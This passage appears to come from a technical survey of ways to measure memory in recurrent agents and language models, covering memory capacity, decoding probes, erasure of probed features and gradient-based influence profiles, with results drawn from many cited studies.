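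Sparse or ring-shaped connections mainly make a linear network's memory capacity easier to calculate, but studies that missed this concluded that they increase it. *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing* (2025) still reports that such designs, including circular shifts, have a higher capacity than random connections. Ballarin and colleagues propose methods that keep the directions perpendicular during the calculation and recover the full capacity of $N$.

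The exact theory also assumes that the units have no noise. A readout that magnifies a trace 34,000 times would magnify any noise in that unit equally, so a physical device or a noisy network could not use all of its theoretical capacity. With noise, the design of the connections may affect how much capacity is usable, but the noise-free total does not measure this.

### Rescaling the input

Total memory capacity does vary among nonlinear networks, but it depends on the size of the input as well as on the network. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, proved that making the input larger can reduce a single network's total from $N$ to 1.

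Their proof uses inputs of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, and units whose response is exactly linear near zero and exactly constant, at +1 or −1, beyond some threshold. If $\sigma$ is small enough, every unit stays in the linear range, so the network behaves as a linear network and its capacity is $N$. If $\sigma$ is large enough, the present input drives every unit past the threshold, and the signals from the other units are too weak to bring any unit back below it. The state can then take only two values, one for each sign of the present input. A readout can recover that input perfectly but cannot recover any earlier input, so the capacity is 1.

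The proof covers these two extremes. For the range between them, Ballarin and colleagues simulated networks of 30 units with three kinds of random weights. Memory capacity started close to the maximum of 30 for some kinds, and fell to 1 for all of them as the inputs grew. Common response functions such as tanh are only approximately linear near zero, but for small enough inputs the deviation from linearity is smaller than the rounding error.

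They conclude that the existing definition of memory capacity "has no practical value" for comparing networks, because the total is the same for linear networks whatever their design and depends on a choice the experimenter makes for nonlinear networks. They concede that it may offer some insight into how a given network handles a given input sequence.

### Measures that remain useful

Part of this criticism does not apply to the curve over lags. In a linear network, the curve does not depend on the size of the input. Ballarin and colleagues also proved that, for almost all linear networks, it depends only on the connections between the units, not on the input weights $\mathbf{C}$. In a nonlinear network, the curve changes with the input, so anyone reporting it needs to describe the input that produced it.

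The natural input to use is the one from the agent's own task. For the latch agent, a cue followed by zeros gives a share of 1 at lag 100. But inputs from a real task usually depend on one another, so a readout can sometimes reconstruct past inputs without any memory. If a camera image barely changes from one step to the next, for example, a readout can reconstruct the image from ten steps ago using only the present one. Gonon and colleagues extended the definition of memory capacity and its bounds to such inputs. Their upper bound depends on both the number of units and how strongly the inputs correlate over time. They also defined a forecasting capacity, which measures how well the state predicts future inputs.

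Dambre and colleagues also broadened the measure in 2012. Their information processing capacity measures how well a linear readout can recover any function of the past inputs, such as the product of the last two, as well as the inputs themselves. The functions must be uncorrelated with one another so that nothing is counted twice. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) builds them from Legendre polynomials, a standard family of such functions. Jaeger's measure is the part of this capacity that comes from functions of degree 1. If the network has the echo state property, the total over all degrees equals the number of units the readout uses.

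Capacity missing from linear memory can go to nonlinear functions of the inputs. The latch agent's shares add up to only 0.999, just under the usual minimum of 1, because about 0.001 of its capacity goes to the product of the last three inputs. *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity* (Takasu and Aoyagi, 2025) reports the same shift on a larger scale in simulated random networks. As more units were connected to the readout, each additional unit added less linear memory than the one before, because all the units respond to the same input and their activity overlaps. As linear memory levelled off, capacity for cubic functions of the inputs rose, followed by capacity for functions of higher degree.

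The broader measure still depends on input size. When large inputs saturate every unit, the state has only two values, and the total over all degrees is also 1. For smaller inputs, the size affects which functions the network can compute. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) maps the capacity for a nonlinear function against the spread of the inputs and the strength of the connections. The map has a linear and a nonlinear region, and the boundary between them is sharper in larger networks.

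### Capacity inferred from behaviour

All these measures need access to the network's state, and most also need artificial inputs. *Memory Lens*, the method of Dann and colleagues, needs neither, because it estimates its information terms from recorded behaviour. Their sum, $M_1 + M_2 + \dots$, is a lower bound on the logarithm of the number of memory states the agent must have.

For the proof, suppose the observer knows everything that happened after step $k$. Anything older can then affect the action only through the memory state at step $k$, so it can provide no more information about the action than that state contains. This is at most $\log K$ bits for a memory with $K$ possible states.

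In a T-maze with a 50-step corridor, the sign adds one bit of information about the turn at the junction and none about the other moves. Averaged over the episode's 51 actions, this is about 0.02 bits per action. The theorem also holds for a chosen subset of moments, so the observer can count only the turns at the junction. The estimate is then one bit, which means the agent has at least two memory states.

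The bound can be far below the amount of information the agent stores. Information about an action cannot exceed the uncertainty of the action, so for an agent with 18 possible actions, the bound is at most about 4.2 bits at any one step, however much the agent stores. The method also misses information the agent holds for a later decision, such as the robot arm's two bits during its first wait.

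Dann and colleagues tested only the shortest lags in the 49 Atari agents, because the agents' networks took four frames as input. They pooled all the actions of each agent and estimated how much the three older frames added. Because unrelated events can seem connected by chance when data are limited, they also replaced the recorded actions with random ones 100 times and kept an estimate only if it was at least as high as 95 of the 100 resulting values.

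Memory use is much harder to measure at long lags. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact number of memory states would take infeasibly many samples outside toy problems. They chose the information terms because these are easier to estimate, but estimating them also becomes infeasible as the lag grows. Testing whether the step $i$ steps back matters requires many cases in which that step differed but everything since was identical. If each step can take just four equally likely forms, there are about 270 million possible histories of 14 steps, more than the 100 million actions that 10,000 of the longest Atari games in the experiment would contain. At 100 steps, there are about $10^{60}$ possible histories.

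When every recorded history is unique, the entropy terms in the estimate cancel and the result is zero. A zero at a long lag may therefore mean either that the agent ignores the past or that no history occurred twice. The T-maze avoids this ambiguity because its corridor always looks the same and a perfect run has only two possible histories.

Instead of counting, one can train a model to predict the action with and without the memory, and use the improvement in prediction to estimate the information. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, use a closely related quantity as a training goal for robots: how much information the memory adds about the action, given the present observation. Their robot policies learn which 64 pieces of the past to keep. On 16 manipulation tasks, they succeeded 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 17.9 percent for a policy without memory. Estimating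 information through prediction can work for long histories, but the estimate will be too low if the model predicts poorly.

### How many facts a fixed state can recall

Bits are also the natural unit for language models that carry a state of fixed size. The usual test is associative recall, the kind of lookup in lists of random key–value pairs that Park and Yang used. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves a limit on the number of pairs $n$ that such a model can recall with accuracy $1 - \varepsilon$:

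$$n \le \frac{q}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1},$$

where $q$ is the size of the state in bits and $V$ is the number of possible values. Each correct answer requires the state to contain at least the number of bits in the denominator. The values are independent, so these requirements add up, and their sum cannot exceed $q$. The length of the text does not appear in the formula. A transformer with a full cache escapes the limit only because its state keeps growing.

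Real models remain far below this limit. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured several forms of linear attention, which replaces the transformer's growing cache with a fixed table $S$. In the simplest form, the model writes each key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ into the table by addition, and reads it with a query $q$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

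If the keys were all perpendicular, a query that matched one key would return exactly that key's value. A small table has room for only a few perpendicular keys, so the result also contains traces of other values. This interference grows with every pair added.

With a table of 1,024 numbers, the model could recall about 32 pairs. Across tables of different sizes, it needed about 32 numbers per pair. Changing the number of trained parameters while keeping the table the same size made little difference to how many pairs it could recall. With 4,096 possible values and 32-bit numbers, Zhou's formula would allow the same 1,024-number table to hold about 3,300 pairs at 90 percent accuracy, roughly 100 times as many as the model recalled.

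Other architectures show a similar dependence on state size. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that recall in a simplified multi-layer Mamba depends on the number of layers multiplied by the state size, not on either alone. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), gated linear attention needs a larger state to reach 90 percent accuracy as the number of pairs increases.

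Models that recall the same total amount can still remember different parts of the past. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested several designs on copying random sequences, and designs with equal state size recalled similar numbers of symbols. But DeltaNet, which partly erases the old value under a key before writing a new one, copied the last 16 symbols 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For plain linear attention, the ratio was 0.88. As with the two leaky agents, this difference is visible only when accuracy is measured by position.

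A network can fail to recall information even when its state is not full. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, trained small recurrent networks that could recall 32 pairs when the questions came directly after the list. When irrelevant symbols separated the list from the question, the same kinds of network were at chance with only 4 pairs, even at the shortest gaps tested. This doesn't look like a capacity limit, since 4 pairs should be easier to hold than 32, or like fading memory, since accuracy should then be higher at short gaps than at long ones.

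Boesch and Wee changed only the training, varying the distance between list and question, and accuracy in one network rose from 0.021 to 1.000. Training succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with this change, compared with 1 of 10 without it.

Larger language models also leave capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer only on recall, with a state as large as that of one layer in their language models, and it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. They also tested whether a complete DeltaNet language model with about 340 million parameters could repeat a 4,096-token passage it had just read, given the correct preceding words at each step. After ordinary training, it predicted about half the tokens, no more than it could guess from those words alone. After extra training on copying, it predicted 99.8 percent with a state of the same size.

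That extra training damaged the model's ordinary language ability, reducing its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.4 to 22.4 percent on text it had not already seen. A milder method repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that were easier to predict from distant context. Applied during the last fifth of training, it raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four designs, but slightly worsened general language modelling. Ordinary text does little to train this kind of recall. In a sample of the training text, only 1.7 percent of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same passage.

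## Decoding past observations from the agent's state

Unlike a language model, a robot controller cannot report what it saw thirty steps ago, so an experimenter has to decode this from its state with a probe. Tests of memory capacity usually feed the network random numbers, but decoding uses the agent's own task, so it measures how much the state retains of what the agent normally sees.

### One probe per lag

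The experimenter freezes the trained agent's parameters, runs the agent for many episodes, and records its state $h_t$ and its observation at every step. For each lag $k$, the experimenter trains a separate probe to predict a feature of the observation at step $t-k$ from $h_t$ alone, then scores it on held-out episodes. Consecutive states are often nearly identical, so if the data were split by step instead of by episode, a probe could do well on an unseen step by memorizing the steps around it.

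A common score for a numerical feature is the share of its variance that the probe recovers. With a linear probe and independent random inputs, this score is the memory capacity at lag $k$. Plotting the score against the lag gives a decoding curve, and the retained horizon is the largest lag at which the curve is still above a suitable baseline.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) measured such scores for a simulated drone crossing a 20-metre square among ten moving intruders. The drone receives delayed and patchy tracks of at most three intruders, and it sees its destination for only 5 steps in every 45. Its policy is an LSTM with 64 units. Linear probes recovered the drone's current position with scores of 0.80 to 0.86 and its current distance to the nearest intruder with a score of 0.72.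 The scores were 0.72 to 0.84 for the same quantities ten steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 for those 30 steps earlier.

Some of the score at lag 30 may reflect inference from the present, although the results resemble a slowly fading memory. The probes could also predict the distance to the nearest intruder 10 and 30 steps in the future, with scores of 0.70 and 0.69. The state cannot have stored future observations, but it contains enough about the present situation to predict later distances, and the same information helps a probe estimate earlier ones.

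### What the score has to beat

The most direct way to separate memory from what can be inferred from the present observation is to train a second set of probes on that observation alone. Only the difference in accuracy between the probes on the agent's state and this baseline is evidence of memory. In the T-maze, the baseline is at chance because the view at the junction is the same for both signs. For a camera moving slowly through a room, the baseline may be close to perfect at short lags.

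A second control replaces the trained agent with an untrained network of the same design and feeds it the same recorded observations. Wang, He and Jin found that random recurrent networks can retain a good deal of information. If the untrained network's curve is as high as the trained agent's, training did not create the memory. Both networks need the same observations because an untrained agent choosing its own actions would encounter different ones, which might be easier or harder to decode.

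The probe's capacity also needs a limit, because a large enough probe can decode facts that the agent's later layers could never extract. But a probe that is too simple misses facts that those layers routinely use.

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) builds these controls into a benchmark called Memory Maze. A scripted explorer walks through randomly generated mazes for 1,000 steps at a time. A recurrent network receives the explorer's first-person camera images and learns to predict what comes next. A probe then predicts the layout of the maze's walls from the network's state. Most of the maze is out of view at any moment, so a correct layout has to come largely from earlier observations, though the benchmark does not measure accuracy separately for each lag. The paper scores the probe only on the second half of each episode, by which time the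 explorer has seen most of the maze.

| Wall prediction, percent of tiles correct | Small maze (9×9) | Large maze (15×15) |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every maze | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Present image only | 84.1 | 78.7 |
| Best recurrent network | 94.0 | 80.5 |
| Network trained directly to predict the walls | 99.7 | 88.5 |

The first two rows show that a score of 80.5 percent in the large maze is weak evidence of memory, because the present image alone gives 78.7 percent. The best network closed about 63 percent of the gap between the present-image baseline and the directly trained network in the small maze, and about 18 percent in the large one.

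The benchmark's standard probe is a network with four hidden layers. A linear probe performed poorly, partly because the probe also receives the explorer's position and has to combine it with the state to place walls on a fixed grid. Accuracy rose with each added layer up to the fourth and barely improved after that. To check that this accuracy did not come from the probe alone, Pasukonis and colleagues applied the probe to an untrained recurrent network, where it barely beat the constant guess.

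Using the same probe on two architectures can be impractical when their states differ greatly in size. In *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023), one state-space model's state typically had 64 times as many dimensions as the recurrent network's, so the paper probed a related model with a smaller state instead.

A probe of the agent's hidden vector can also be compared with a probe of the environment's true present state. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) made this comparison for a different target, testing whether recurrent policies encode how the best achievable future cost would change if the system's state changed slightly. A linear function of the true state explained 87 percent of the variance in this quantity. A GRU's hidden vector also explained 87 percent, so its score gave no evidence that it encoded anything beyond the current state. An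 LSTM reached 73 percent, and a selective state-space model 91 percent. In a temporal decoding test, the same comparison would show which facts about the past can be inferred from the environment's present state, including the parts the agent cannot observe.

### Agents that navigate without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, combined decoding with several tests of behaviour. Their agents had to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It received only the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to its starting point, and its previous action, and had no camera or touch sensor. The policy was an LSTM with three layers of 512 units, whose hidden vectors and memory cells together formed a state of 3,072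 numbers.

After about 2 billion steps of training, the agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of episodes in houses they had never visited, while an agent without memory almost never did. Wijmans and colleagues also measured path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, with failures counted as zero. The blind agents averaged 62.9 percent. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46 percent, even when given the better direction to turn at each wall. The blind agents spent most of their time close to walls, apparently because they could detect walls only by bumping into them.

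An agent can detect a collision when it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes, but this requires memory of the previous position. A linear probe on the agent's state identified with 98 percent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. The accuracy was still 96 percent when the probe used only the ten most informative of the state's 3,072 numbers.

#### How much history the agents need

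To test longer memory, Wijmans and colleagues reset the LSTM's state to zeros before each action and fed it only the last $k$ observations. Performance kept rising until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

This figure is less exact than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the limit puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, because its state looks as if the episode had begun in the middle of a route that the agent might not have chosen from that point. This could cause some of the loss at small $k$. Second, the goals were at most 30 metres away by the shortest route, so many episodes probably ended well before step 1,000. A limit of 1,000 steps removes nothing from those episodes, so the levelling-off partly reflects the length of the task.

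Wijmans and colleagues addressed the first problem by training new agents with fixed memory limits. These agents did better at a given limit than the original ones, but even at 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory. This is firmer evidence that observations more than 256 steps old help with the task.

#### Past positions and forgotten detours

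Wijmans and colleagues trained separate decoders to predict the agent's earlier position from its present state, for lags up to 256. At lag 100, the average error was 1.0 metre. Baseline decoders trained on states from unrelated episodes had an average error of 3.2 metres.

That baseline removes the present observation along with the memory, so it is easier to beat than a probe on the present observation would be. The agent always observes how far it is from its starting point. At step 100 of an episode, its position 100 steps earlier is the starting point, so a decoder can identify that position without memory. Later in the episode, a decoder could still guess that the agent had been somewhere between the start and its present position.

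The decoders recovered positions less accurately on detours, where the route looped back on itself, than on the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues marked detours by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62 percent of them, with an average length of 101 steps. They concluded that the agent remembers what matters for reaching the goal and forgets the rest. This is plausible, but a position on a direct route is also easier to guess from its two ends. A present-only baseline, computed separately for detours and direct stretches, would show how much of the difference is due to forgetting.

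#### Maps

The state also contained information about the layout of the house. A decoder used the final state of an episode to predict which floor areas were open within 2.5 metres of the agent's route. Wijmans and colleagues scored each prediction by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true maps by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5 percent for trained agents and 12.5 percent for untrained networks taken along the same routes. Some of the predicted layout came from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a second wall parallel to it, because houses have corridors.

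For agents with a depth camera, the result was mixed. The overlap was 40.1 percent for the trained agent and 42.9 percent for an untrained one, but the trained agent did better, with 61.8 against 53.1 percent, on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked areas. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence either way on whether sighted agents keep such maps. The trained agent's 40.1 percent was higher than the blind agents' overlap, so without the untrained network for comparison, it would have looked like a better map. A sighted agent may not need a map, since it can look at the walls again when it returns to them.

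#### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether one agent could use the information stored in another's state. After the first agent reached its goal, they copied its final state into a second agent of the same design, which they had trained to start with such a state. They placed the second agent at the first agent's starting point and gave it the same goal. Its path efficiency was 85.0 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the first agent, and slightly above the 83 percent of a sighted agent trained on a larger set of houses.

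Only part of this gain came from the memory. The second agent ran only in episodes that the first had completed, and excluding the failures would by itself raise the first agent's average to about 66 percent. For a fairer comparison, Wijmans and colleagues also trained second agents that started from an empty state, or from the state of an untrained network taken along the same route. The second agent that started with the first agent's memory scored 13 percentage points higher than either.

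The copied state was equally useful for the trip from the goal back to the start. The second agents cut out detours and sometimes crossed areas the first agent had never entered. They could often complete trips of up to 5 metres even with their position sensor switched off. Skipping a detour does not prove that the first agent had forgotten it, because an agent that remembered a dead end would avoid it too.

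This experiment resembles decoding because the second agent learned through training to use the first agent's final state, and so worked as a probe whose output was a route. The experiment shows that the state holds information good enough for finding shortcuts, but the first agent had already finished and did not use that information to take any. In a history swap, researchers instead give the same agent a different past, without retraining it, and observe its next action.

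### Present in the state but unused

The hoarding agent is the clearest example of an agent that does not use information a probe can find in its state. A probe can decode past observations perfectly up to lag 49, but the agent's used horizon is 0.

Transformers may resemble the hoarding agent more than their behaviour suggests. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different inputs almost surely give a transformer language model different internal states. A function with this property is called injective. Write $r(s; \theta)$ for the state at the last position of a text $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. For two different texts, they consider

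$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2,$$

which is zero only if the two states coincide. The proof has three steps:

1. The model consists of smooth operations such as multiplication, exponentials and division by nonzero numbers, which makes $g$ a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that make the last position attend to the first place where the texts differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability 0 of making the states coincide.
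3. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so training does not create coincidences either.

The theorem applies to exact numbers, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the states for 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical in any of their models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no identical states in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even with the internal values rounded to 8 bits.

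If a probe may use unlimited computation, the retained horizon of nearly every such transformer is its full context. This is true whether or not the model has been trained, so this horizon doesn't measure what the model has learned to remember. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result to the model's output probabilities. If the extension holds, changing any earlier word would change those probabilities at least slightly, so the used horizon would also always be the full context unless the experimenter sets a minimum effect size, such as the 1 percent cut-off for the leaky agent.

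The leaky agent also shows that a state can be unique to one history and still be of little practical use for decoding it. If every input is +1 or −1, no two histories of the same length lead to the same state, because 0.9 is not a root of any nonzero polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. In exact arithmetic, the state, a single number, therefore determines the agent's entire past. After 50 inputs, however, about $10^{15}$ possible states lie between −10 and 10, and a linear readout recovers only 2 percent of the variance of the input from ten steps back.

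*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. The states correspond to exactly one text, but computing that text is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues have an efficient method, but it needs the states at every position of the text. It works through the positions in order, trying candidate tokens at each one until it reproduces the recorded state. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 texts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per text. They leave recovery from only the last state to future work.

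Recovery from the last state seems to be much harder. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze a range of language models and trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from the state at the last position. For a small transformer trained on 512-token passages, the decoder identified 5.0 percent of the tokens, compared with 4.7 percent for an untrained one. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it identified 5.3 percent, rising to 35 percent when the input was only 16 tokens long. Badger's explanation is that predicting the next word usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make one vector store the whole passage. The same small transformer retained 33.5 percent of the tokens when Badger trained it to reproduce its input.

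The results of Badger and of Nikolaou and colleagues are compatible, because Badger measured what a decoder could learn with limited compute, while Nikolaou and colleagues proved what is possible in principle. They also looked at different parts of the model. A transformer agent's state is its whole store of past steps, so a low score for one vector at the last position doesn't mean that attention cannot reach the rest. A retained horizon is only meaningful together with the part of the state probed, the kind of probe, and the effort spent training it.

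### Used by the agent but missed by the probe

A probe can also miss information that the agent relies on. Suppose a T-maze agent has two memory units. At the road sign, it sets the first to +1 or −1 at random. It sets the second to the same value if the sign points north and to the opposite value if it points south. At the junction, it multiplies the two units and turns north if the product is positive, so it always turns the correct way. A linear probe on the two units does no better than chance, because each unit is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whichever way the sign points, and no weighted sum of the two separates north from south. A probe with one hidden layer could learn the product and decode the cue perfectly.

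The agent's code for an observation can also change over time. For example, an agent might store the sign in a single memory unit as +1 or −1 and flip that value at every step. A probe fitted to states from ten steps after the sign is always right on those states but always wrong one step later, even though the agent still stores the sign. Fitting a separate probe for each lag solves the problem in this example, but only if the code at a given lag is the same in every episode.

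In some flights in the drone study by Conrad and colleagues, a supervisor (such as a collision-avoidance system or a remote pilot) took over the steering for 10 or 20 steps and then handed it back. The LSTM continued to update its state while the supervisor flew. The study compared each interrupted flight with an uninterrupted one that had the same starting conditions. Probes fitted to uninterrupted flights did worse on states recorded after an interruption. The state had either lost information or held the same information in a different form.

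Conrad and colleagues used two measures to tell whether an interruption removed information from the agent's state or only changed how the state encodes it. The first takes the fall in the probe's score and subtracts the extra error that comes from applying the probe to a kind of state it was not fitted on. The second fits a new probe to the interrupted flights and compares its score with the original probe's score on uninterrupted flights. If the interruption only changed the encoding, the new probe should be able to learn it, and the gap between the two scores should close.

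After the first correction, the gaps were smaller for present quantities than for past ones, as would be expected if information had become less accessible, since new observations can restore information about where things are but not about where they were. Flights with larger gaps also failed more often. In the quarter of flights with the smallest gaps, 39 percent failed while their uninterrupted twins succeeded, compared with 54 percent in the quarter with the largest gaps. The association remained after accounting for how far the interruption had pushed the drone off course.

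To test the state's effect directly, Conrad and colleagues inserted the LSTM state from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight at the moment of handback. The drone's position and current observation stayed the same, but the collision rate increased by 4.6 percent. However, resetting the altered state to zero at handback led to more collisions than keeping it.

These measures can rule out a change from one linear code to another, but not a change to a nonlinear code. If the interruption had turned a linear code into something like the two-unit product above, every linear probe would score lower, even a newly fitted one. Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that lower scores need not mean the information is gone, and recommend repeating the test with nonlinear probes.

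### Erasing what the probe found

If a probe can locate a fact in the agent's state, an experimenter can try to remove that fact and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed this method, called amnesic probing, for language models in 2021. They trained a linear classifier to read a property such as a word's part of speech, removed the directions in the state that the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier could beat chance, then measured how much worse the model had become at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that property.

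In the T-maze, the method would remove the north–south direction from the agent's state just before the junction. If the agent then turned at random, it had been using the cue, but if it still turned correctly, it had been getting the answer from somewhere else. Erasing any of the 49 old observations from the hoarding agent's state would make no difference, which agrees with its used horizon of 0.

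Later methods try to remove less from the states. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) uses a single calculation to make the average state the same for every value of the property, while changing the states as little as possible. A linear classifier then cannot predict the property better than a constant guess.

The result can still mislead in both directions. The two-unit agent's average state is already the same for north and south, so LEACE would change nothing and the agent would still use the cue to turn correctly. A transformer can keep copies of a fact in several steps' entries, so erasing one leaves the others available. Timing also matters, because erasing the cue during the robot arm's first wait would have no visible effect until the grasp.

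Erasure can also remove more than the intended property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that a probing classifier often relies on features that are only correlated with the property, so removing its directions destroys those features too. For example, a blind navigator's memory of a collision may overlap with its memory of where the wall is. If performance drops after the collision direction is removed, the loss of either memory could be the cause. Because any deletion may also put the network in an unfamiliar state, Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with the removal of an equal number of random directions.

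An experiment in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) suggests that comparisons other than random directions are also worth making. Bell found the 128 directions in a middle layer along which small changes most affected a language model's prediction error. Deleting all 128 from Mistral-7B changed the predicted word probabilities by only 0.06 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), while deleting everything else changed them by several nats. The pattern was reversed in the older GPT-2 models. A network may therefore be able to work largely without the directions to which it is most sensitive.

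Researchers can also do the opposite of erasure and train an agent to retain more information. Pasukonis and colleagues did this in Memory Maze, where the agent's task was to find coloured objects. They added a training signal that rewarded the agent for encoding the objects' locations in its state. In mazes of intermediate size, this raised the number of objects it found per episode from 31 to 45. The signal could have improved the agent's perception as well as its memory, but the result is hard to explain unless the agent used at least some of what it had learned to encode.

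## Gradients: how sensitive an action is to earlier inputs

The Jacobian of an agent's action with respect to its earlier observations measures how sensitive the action is to each of them. Plotting the size of its entries against lag gives an influence profile of the agent. Unlike erasing a stored fact to test whether the agent uses it, this method doesn't require the experimenter to choose a fact first.

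### The product of Jacobians in a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, an observation from $k$ steps ago can reach the present action only through the hidden vectors in between. If $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$ and the action scores $y_t$ depend on $h_t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_{t-k}} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t-k+1}}{\partial h_{t-k}}\;\frac{\partial h_{t-k}}{\partial o_{t-k}}.$$

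The middle of this product contains one Jacobian for each step of the lag. The product is a matrix, which researchers usually reduce to a single number, such as the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

A linear network, $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bo_t$ with $y_t = Ch_t$, has the same Jacobian $A$ at every step, so the whole expression is $CA^kB$. An eigenvector of $A$ is a direction that multiplication by $A$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scale factor. If the eigenvectors $v_i$ span the whole state space, then

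$$CA^kB = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,(Cv_i)(w_i^\top B),$$

where $w_i^\top B$ is the amount of direction $v_i$ in the input. Each component fades with lag if its eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, and grows if the magnitude is above 1. In a network with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.99, the first component loses 99.9 percent of its size within ten steps, while the second takes 69 steps to lose half. At long lags, only the component with the largest eigenvalue matters.

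At short lags, the eigenvalues can be a poor predictor of the gradient. In a chain of 11 units where each unit passes its value to the next and the last unit's value is discarded, all the eigenvalues are 0, yet an input to the first unit reaches the last unchanged after ten steps. This network solves Copy-10, and its gradient is 1 at lag 10 and 0 at every other lag.

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes from step to step. For the simple tanh network, it is the recurrent weight matrix $U$ with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh at the corresponding unit. That slope is at most 1, and it is close to 0 when the unit's output is near -1 or 1. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proved that the product of these Jacobians shrinks at least exponentially if the largest singular value of $U$, which is the most $U$ can stretch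 any vector, is less than $1/\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for tanh. They state the condition for the largest eigenvalue, but their proof needs the largest singular value, which can be bigger.

The gates of an LSTM slow this decay. Each step multiplies the derivative along the memory cells by the forget gate, which can stay close to 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) derives a similar bound for state-space models whose update depends on the input. This bound contains the product of the decay factors over the steps in between.

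### Why a transformer's gradient need not fade

Attention has no such product over time. Let a single attention layer compute keys $k_i = W_Kx_i$ and values $v_i = W_Vx_i$ from the input $x_i$ at each step, and return the weighted average $\bar v = \sum_i a_iv_i$. For any step $i$ before the present one,

$$\frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial x_i} = a_i\left(W_V + \frac{(v_i - \bar v)\,q^\top W_K}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

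The first term is the effect of changing the stored value. The second is the effect of changing the key, which changes how much attention that step receives. Both terms are proportional to the attention weight $a_i$, and neither contains the lag, so a transformer's derivative with respect to the road sign need not shrink as the corridor gets longer.

Distance can still affect gradients through the attention weights. If a layer spreads its attention evenly over $n$ steps, the derivative for each step is proportional to $1/n$, which falls far more slowly than an exponential. Stacking layers multiplies Jacobians, but the number of factors depends on the number of layers, not the lag. *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks* (2020) gives formal guarantees for gradients in recurrent networks that also use attention.

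*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) tested how well attention weights approximate the Jacobian of a whole language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers ranked the tokens in each of 85 documents twice, once by the attention each token received, weighted by the size of what each attention head passed on, and once by the token's total influence on the outputs according to the Jacobian. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.635, versus 0.022 when the rankings came from different documents. Attention is therefore a usable but rough substitute for the gradient. Because the comparison removed the effect of token position, the result applies to which tokens matter, not to how quickly influence falls with lag.

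### Vanishing gradients in training and in measurement

"Vanishing gradient" usually refers to a problem in training. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ using the derivative of an error $E_t$, which is a sum over lags:

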